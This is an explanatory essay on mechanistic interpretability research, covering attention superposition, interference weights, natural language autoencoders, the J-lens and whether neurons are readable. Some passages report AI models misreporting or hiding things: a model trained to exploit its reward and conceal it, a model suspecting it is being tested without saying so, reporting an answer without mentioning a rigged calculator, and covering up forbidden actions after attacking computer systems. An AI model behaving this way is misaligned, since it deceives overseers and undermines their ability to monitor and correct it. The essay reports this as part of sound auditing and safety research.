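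Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answered "B". The heads responsible matched a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B with a query-side feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. They supported this account by weakening the "correct answer" feature on B and adding it to other options. But they couldn't trace how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the earlier steps.

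In another case, when the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and others did so if they didn't. The researchers had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also appeared to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

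The expansion explains attention scores, but the attention a token receives after the softmax also depends on the other tokens' scores. A head may attend to one token because the others scored low, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand.

### A more cautious view of the obstacles

Anthropic's team had become more careful about attention superposition by May 2026. In *HeadVis*, a paper on a tool for inspecting heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) suspect that some attentional features span several heads, but they have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They want an example of a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when a few are viewed together. The 2025 comparison had shown that mixing heads helps on average, but it did not establish any such case.

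Luger and colleagues also distinguish superposition from polysemanticity. Later layers can separate a head's behaviours from its output alone, because a head can write in many directions, whereas a neuron writes in only one, so if it has several meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku links each newline to an earlier one, and also links the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and the pieces of a long word. It may do this without superposition. Although this head is fairly simple, neither its attention patterns nor its feature pairs had revealed that it attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

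A head can also be hard to interpret when it has only one behaviour. The head that selected multiple-choice answers also worked on sentiment labels and dialogue, using different features each time. In each case it seemed to find content that the model had marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues guess that this is a single rule, but it may involve too many directions to break into simple parts. They list such high-rank features as a separate obstacle, alongside polysemantic heads, attention superposition and ignorance of what attentional features look like.

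The main outside attempt to break up attention layers is low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), He, Wang and colleagues trained thousands of small heads to reproduce an attention layer's output. Each head writes in a single direction, and only a few are active on any token. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replaced the 12 original heads in each layer, with 64 active per token.

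He and colleagues then measured how many original heads it took to account for 90% of each Lorsa head's output. About half of the Lorsa heads needed one, a quarter needed two and the rest needed more. The paper's main text gives a lower figure for the share that spans several heads, about 25%. Either way, the Lorsa heads come from a model trained to imitate the layer's output, so they may not be the layer's own units.

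The Lorsa heads can be very specific. On "36 + 62 =", three heads in Llama-3.1-8B picked up the first number. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits from 4 to 6, and the third to last digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. But because each head writes in only one direction, Lorsa also splits broad behaviours, such as induction, which gets separate heads for "you" and for last names.

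Lorsa also leaves the QK side complicated. Reconstruction became much worse when He and colleagues gave its QK circuits fewer dimensions than the original heads have. Jermyn and colleagues had likewise failed to rebuild attention patterns from one-dimensional pairs. Each rule for where to attend may therefore need several dimensions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for such rules directly by dividing the space that queries and keys share into interpretable, low-dimensional parts.

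### Weights that exist only for lack of space

Attribution graphs explain one prompt at a time. Researchers would like to understand a network more generally by reading the virtual weights between its features. Olah's fourth hurdle is that many of these weights may be interference.

A network that has to copy three features through two dimensions shows why. Let the columns of $\mathbf{W}$ be three unit vectors 120° apart. The network compresses its input to $\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}$ and recovers it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}^T\mathbf{h})$. The virtual weights from inputs to outputs are

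$$\mathbf{W}^T\mathbf{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Perfect copying would need the identity matrix, with zeros off the diagonal. Each −0.5 is just the cosine of the 120° angle between two features, although it looks as if the features inhibit each other. As with the pentagon, the ReLU removes the errors when only one feature is active. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the outputs before the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature comes out at half strength. If all three are active at strength 1, they cancel completely.

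*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) gives two definitions of interference. Under the first, interference is the difference between the network's virtual weights and the ideal weights it would have with enough space. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. The −0.5s above are interference under both definitions. The definitions differ when, for example, the ideal weight is 1 and the network's weight is 0.8. Under the first, the missing 0.2 is interference, while under the second there is none, because removing the weight would raise the loss.

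Researchers can't simply discard small weights, because useful and interfering weights can overlap in size. They did when Olah and colleagues trained a network to fit a more complicated circuit with 128 features into 16 dimensions. Applying either definition to a large model would also take an enormous amount of computation, because the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features. Ten million features have about 100 trillion possible connections.

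Avoiding interference was Anthropic's main reason for studying attribution graphs. A connection between two features matters in a graph only if both are active on the prompt being studied, which leaves out many interference weights. Because these weights are essentially noise, Olah and colleagues think it may be safe to ignore them when studying a model's alignment, but aren't yet convinced. Interference may be one cause of adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model fail.

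### Measuring interference in a trained transformer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson identified interference weights in a trained one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced the model's MLP neurons with 4,096 transcoder features and multiplied out the connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This gave about 331 million virtual weights, more than a hundred times the original number of parameters.

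One of these weights increases the score for "utions" after "IN", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. It is the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output, but the model can still complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". Other parts of the model outweigh it, so it has little effect on the prediction.

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it. Suppose a weight $w$ connects a source with activation $s$ to output token $j$, which the model gives probability $p_j$. If $t$ is the true next token, then, averaging over the training data,

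$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\big]$$

For "utions", $p_j$ is tiny when "IN" is the current token, so even a large $w$ has little effect. The last term is always zero because "utions" is never the true next token. Since $w$ is positive, the logarithm is negative, so removing the weight can only lower the loss. The weight to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Among the weights from "IN", the most effective was to "T" and the second was to "E", both plausible continuations in capitals.

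Large weights are sometimes helpful. For example, a feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters. But the weights of a feature for newlines in code would mislead a reader, because its largest positive direct inputs came from positions in the text, and position signals arriving through attention almost cancelled them.

The most effective weights were nearly all helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Among less effective weights, helpful and harmful ones were mixed, so effectiveness alone couldn't separate them. It did identify many weights that hardly mattered. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats per token, and removing 85% raised it by under 0.1, compared with a total loss of about 3.4. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1%, roughly as many weights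 as the original model had parameters, performance fell sharply.

They also estimated helpfulness for a random sample of 7,765 weights. Of these, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness, 12.7% had no effect, and nearly 40% had negative mean helpfulness. In total, the helpful weights reduced the loss nearly 13 times as much as the harmful ones increased it. By this estimate, keeping 2.4% of the virtual weights would preserve 90% of the total help. That is about 8 million weights, almost three times the original parameter count, and finding them would require measuring every weight. Removing many weights at once could also have effects that don't show up when each is measured separately.

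Turner and colleagues conclude that a better way of scoring weights probably won't produce a much sparser model. They think researchers need a better basis, meaning a different set of units to connect. For example, grouping tokens by language or part of speech might turn thousands of small connections into a few simple ones. Some of their transcoder features were polysemantic, and the four heads probably were too, so part of the density of connections may come from the units they used.

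### Splitting the weights or training them to be sparse

Parameter decomposition looks for different units by taking apart the weights themselves. It gave Bushnaq and colleagues a stable count of components in a small model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), they divide each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices and train a second network to predict which ones matter on a given input. The rest must be removable in any combination, even one chosen to do as much damage as possible. This rules out cases where two components cancel, so that removing both changes nothing but removing only one changes the output.

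Many components were easy to interpret, and the researchers used them to edit how the model predicts emoticons. Some span several attention heads, so one of them could be the example that Luger and colleagues had asked for a day earlier, but only if the behaviour is also hard to interpret in each head alone. The method has not yet been shown to work on large models. Turner and colleagues expect these components to interfere with each other too, because they also communicate through the residual stream.

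Another approach is to train a model from the start with mostly zero weights. Bricken and colleagues had given up on making activations sparse during training. Gao and colleagues, whose work Turner and colleagues review, constrained the weights instead. They isolated small circuits for particular tasks and found that sparser weights made models easier to interpret but less capable, though larger models improved this trade-off. The approach doesn't explain existing models. Drori repeated the experiment and found that the circuits, though small and readable, could misrepresent how even these sparse models compute their answers.

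## Understanding the whole network, and whether the agenda still holds

### From parts to the whole

The fifth hurdle is scalability. A researcher who had cleared the first four would have a list of a model's features and the important weights between them. Each entry might make sense alone, but the list would be too long to read and wouldn't show which entries explain the model's general behaviour.

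Olah had described a way over this hurdle in *Interpretability Dreams*. He compared features and circuits to the assembly instructions of a computer program. Programmers rarely think in those instructions, but with enough effort they can check any higher-level claim against them. Olah expected much of the exciting work in interpretability to happen at higher levels, once the lower level was secure.

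Olah didn't want to start at the top because it is easy to find false support for a plausible idea. For example, some vision models have a dog-head detector, and the layer just before it has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations, would find "dog head" in that earlier layer too, even if the layer has no dog-head detector.

Olah hoped that networks would turn out to have larger-scale structure, meaning patterns within one network that are bigger than a single circuit. In vision models, many features form families whose members differ only in a variable such as orientation or hue. The weights between families follow the same pattern, so one description can replace many separate ones. Language models seem to have families too, such as neurons for "token X in language Y". Features might also be grouped into something like brain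 regions. When researchers trained vision networks with separate branches, related neurons formed in the same branch.

Universality means that the same features and circuits recur in different networks. If it holds, work on one model carries over to the next. If it mostly fails, researchers would have to pick a few important models and, as Olah puts it, hope they stop changing every year.

He also wanted macroscopic correspondences, which link circuits to large-scale measurements such as the training loss. The best example is the induction head, whose formation causes a visible bump in a language model's loss curve. Olah speculated that every circuit lowers the loss and that some circuits can form only after others. A map of these dependencies might explain scaling laws, the regular way models improve with size.

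Most of his examples come from vision models. He thought superposition hid similar structure in language models, because a network that overlaps features has reason to keep related ones apart. Progress on the fifth hurdle therefore depended partly on the others.

The alternative was automated interpretability, in which AI systems do the analysis. Olah saw a significant chance that it would prove very important, but he preferred an account that people could follow themselves. This was partly a matter of taste, and he mentioned the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which no human can take in. More practically, he worried about whether to trust an AI to audit other AIs. If researchers had to rely on one, interpretability might fail in the same cases as other safety methods.

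### Starting from a higher level

Attribution graphs gave researchers a first chance to describe a large model's behaviour in terms of its parts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Anthropic's team used them to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active at the end of that line, before the model began the next. The researchers grouped related features by hand to make the diagram readable, so the method did not produce the higher-level description itself. The account also covers only one prompt, and most other prompts they tried gave less insight.

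A year later, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, skipped the parts altogether. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and has to produce the vector again, as $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, which the researchers measure as the fraction of variance explained:

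$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation. This objective doesn't require readable text, and some early runs degenerated into gibberish while their scores rose. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text, which gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

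When they ran an NLA on the same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6, the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with the new rhyme.

The method has also been useful in audits. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. NLAs also picked up signs that the model suspected it was being tested. The researchers flagged a transcript if the NLA's description of at least one of 50 sampled tokens showed this suspicion. They flagged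 4% of the ordinary coding sessions used as a control, and more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced the suspicion.

The main weakness is that NLA descriptions can include invented claims. A description may name a particular king when the text is only about his dynasty. Broad themes are more reliable than details, especially when they recur over several tokens, but the researchers could check this only for claims about the text, because they can't look up what the model was thinking. The results also depend on the layer. In a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide that it was doing so, an NLA just before the middle layer revealed the motive, while NLAs two-thirds of the way through missed it.

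In one audit case, a high-level method supplied a hypothesis and a low-level method tested it, which comes close to the division of labour Olah had in mind. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph then confirmed that features for "ends with 91" were active before the calculator ran and outweighed the features for the calculator's result.

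Anthropic's "global workspace" study of July 2026 introduced another way to read a model's state, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It measures how small changes in a layer's activations affect later computation and averages the result over many tokens. This gives one linear map per layer, which turns an activation into a list of words for the concepts it represents. Some tokens give very erratic measurements, which can make the average noisy. In October, Anthropic described a version that groups similar activations, fits a map to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. This version was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

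NLAs and the J-lens bypass the fifth hurdle. Both describe what a model represents at some point in terms people can use, but neither builds that description from features and circuits or explains how the model arrived at the representation. NLAs also directly raise Olah's question of trust, because the verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues answer that the verbaliser's training rewards a full account of the activation, so it may be honest even where the original model would not be.

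### Whether neurons were readable all along

Four of Olah's five hurdles come from superposition or from the attempt to undo it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argued that the field had adopted the idea of superposition based on misread evidence that he had helped produce. In 2019, he and Olah found a circuit in the vision model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as the network storing the car feature in superposition for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

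A new explanation for the neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts is that it detects a V shape common to both. Cammarata found this, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in the new version. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also largely interpretable. Smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as one for all cars, whereas superposition would predict neurons that combine unrelated things.

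Language models are the more important case. A neuron in many current ones has an activation of the form

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

where $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{u}$ are learned weights and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The neuron adds $a\mathbf{w}$ to the residual stream, with $\mathbf{w}$ fixed. Since $a$ can be negative, the neuron can push in two opposite directions, and Cammarata counts these "poles" separately. In Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and 7% have two related ones, while 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI judged about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

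He thinks much of the apparent mixture comes from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts detecting things related to what it already detects as training continues. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages are preliminary and depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing.

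In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed in November with tests on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert layers on each pass raised the loss by 2.9%. They then traced which other components drove each neuron and which used its output, and grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that far outweighed the rest. For example, one neuron had a dominant mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

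AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The second model was right 95% of the time, though the comparison was with random text, which made the test easy. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, where 100% is the most such a replacement could repair. The descriptions work best for strong activations, which account for most of the neurons' influence.

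Later that month, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's Fellows Program, looked at what neurons output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. It adds "John" in both cases, so it looks polysemantic only if one ignores its output.

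Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to read neurons' outputs and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

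The 1% figure measures something narrower than whether a neuron has one meaning. The John neuron counts as clean even though later layers receive the same vector from it for a hacking tool and an evangelist, and need other information to tell them apart. The figure also depends on the J-lens, which is noisy.

Other evidence is mixed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and had used the neurons to trace circuits. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early vision model, neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components did. Principal components are the directions in which activations vary most. Both results could hold if newer architectures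 are cleaner, as Cammarata believes.

Critics quoted by MIT Technology Review were less impressed by Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's standard for understanding is strict. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents tiny networks that ARC trained on algorithmic tasks. The largest that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and a serious attempt to understand one with 432 parameters failed. By this standard, a network whose neurons are easy to label can still be far from understood.

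### What would be left of the list

If neurons are as readable as these studies suggest, the hurdle of missing features changes most. A model's neurons form a complete, finite list, so researchers need no dictionary and there is no reconstruction error. They also need no replacement model, which might compute the answer differently. But a network with a few million neurons can't give each of the billion features Olah estimated its own neuron. It would have to represent most of them, including the San Francisco coffee shops in his example, by combinations of neurons, and researchers would have to learn to read those combinations.

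Cross-layer superposition would also be easier to handle. If the same direction means roughly the same thing in most layers, researchers can add up what neurons in different layers contribute to a concept without training a crosscoder. The experiments on facts suggest that these contributions are still widely spread.

The neuron studies leave attention superposition where it was, because they concern MLP neurons and not attention heads.

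Interference weights would remain too. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that polysemanticity and superposition are different claims, and the output directions of readable neurons can still overlap. Far more neurons write to the residual stream than it has dimensions, so their output directions can't all be at right angles, and many neurons must have some direct effect on unrelated neurons. Neurons are now a candidate for the better units that Turner and colleagues called for, but no one has repeated their interference measurement using neurons.

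Readable neurons would not solve scalability on their own, because there would still be millions of them, too many for people to read. But they would let researchers look for families and regions directly, without waiting for superposition to be solved.

### The change of priorities

By then two of the leading teams had moved away from full reverse-engineering. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had spent the past year turning to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. The team measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for these problems. Nanda and colleagues also advise researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and to set a time limit on work driven by curiosity.

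Neel Nanda, who helped found the field, had lost confidence in its most ambitious version. Introducing an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin reports Nanda's view that this version is "probably dead" because the technical and practical barriers are too great. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named as an influence Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. That work addressed a problem in a current model without first decomposing the whole network.

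Anthropic's interpretability team later changed its focus too. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team's main focus had historically been to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, which is the programme Olah drew up his list for while at Anthropic. Over the past year, the team had shifted substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models' thinking at different levels of abstraction.

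Lindsey's reasons include new demands on the team. Models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what they were "thinking" at the time. Reading a model's written reasoning was also becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team also wanted to understand why alignment training often fails to carry over to new situations.

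These are strong reasons to want results soon, but they don't show that partial methods will be enough. Olah's original safety argument was about claims such as "a model will never lie", which cover every situation, including untested ones. He thought, very tentatively, that a complete set of features might let researchers check such a claim by enumerating the features. NLAs and probes can reveal problems only in the cases where people apply them, so they can't rule out problems elsewhere.

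Another objection is to how pragmatic research measures success. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that interpretability methods require more resources than methods that only look at a model's outputs, yet have to beat them on the same tasks. Work then survives because it scored well, whether or not it produced understanding. The post cites NLAs as an example, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given statement. Hilton wants a different change, in which ambitious researchers fully understand slightly complex models before partly understanding enormous ones.

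Neurons may make the choice less stark, since they need no extra training and so take little work to try. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword searches. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. The models did worse on tests of that knowledge, which would normally count as success. Judging by their neurons, though, most of the training methods had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.
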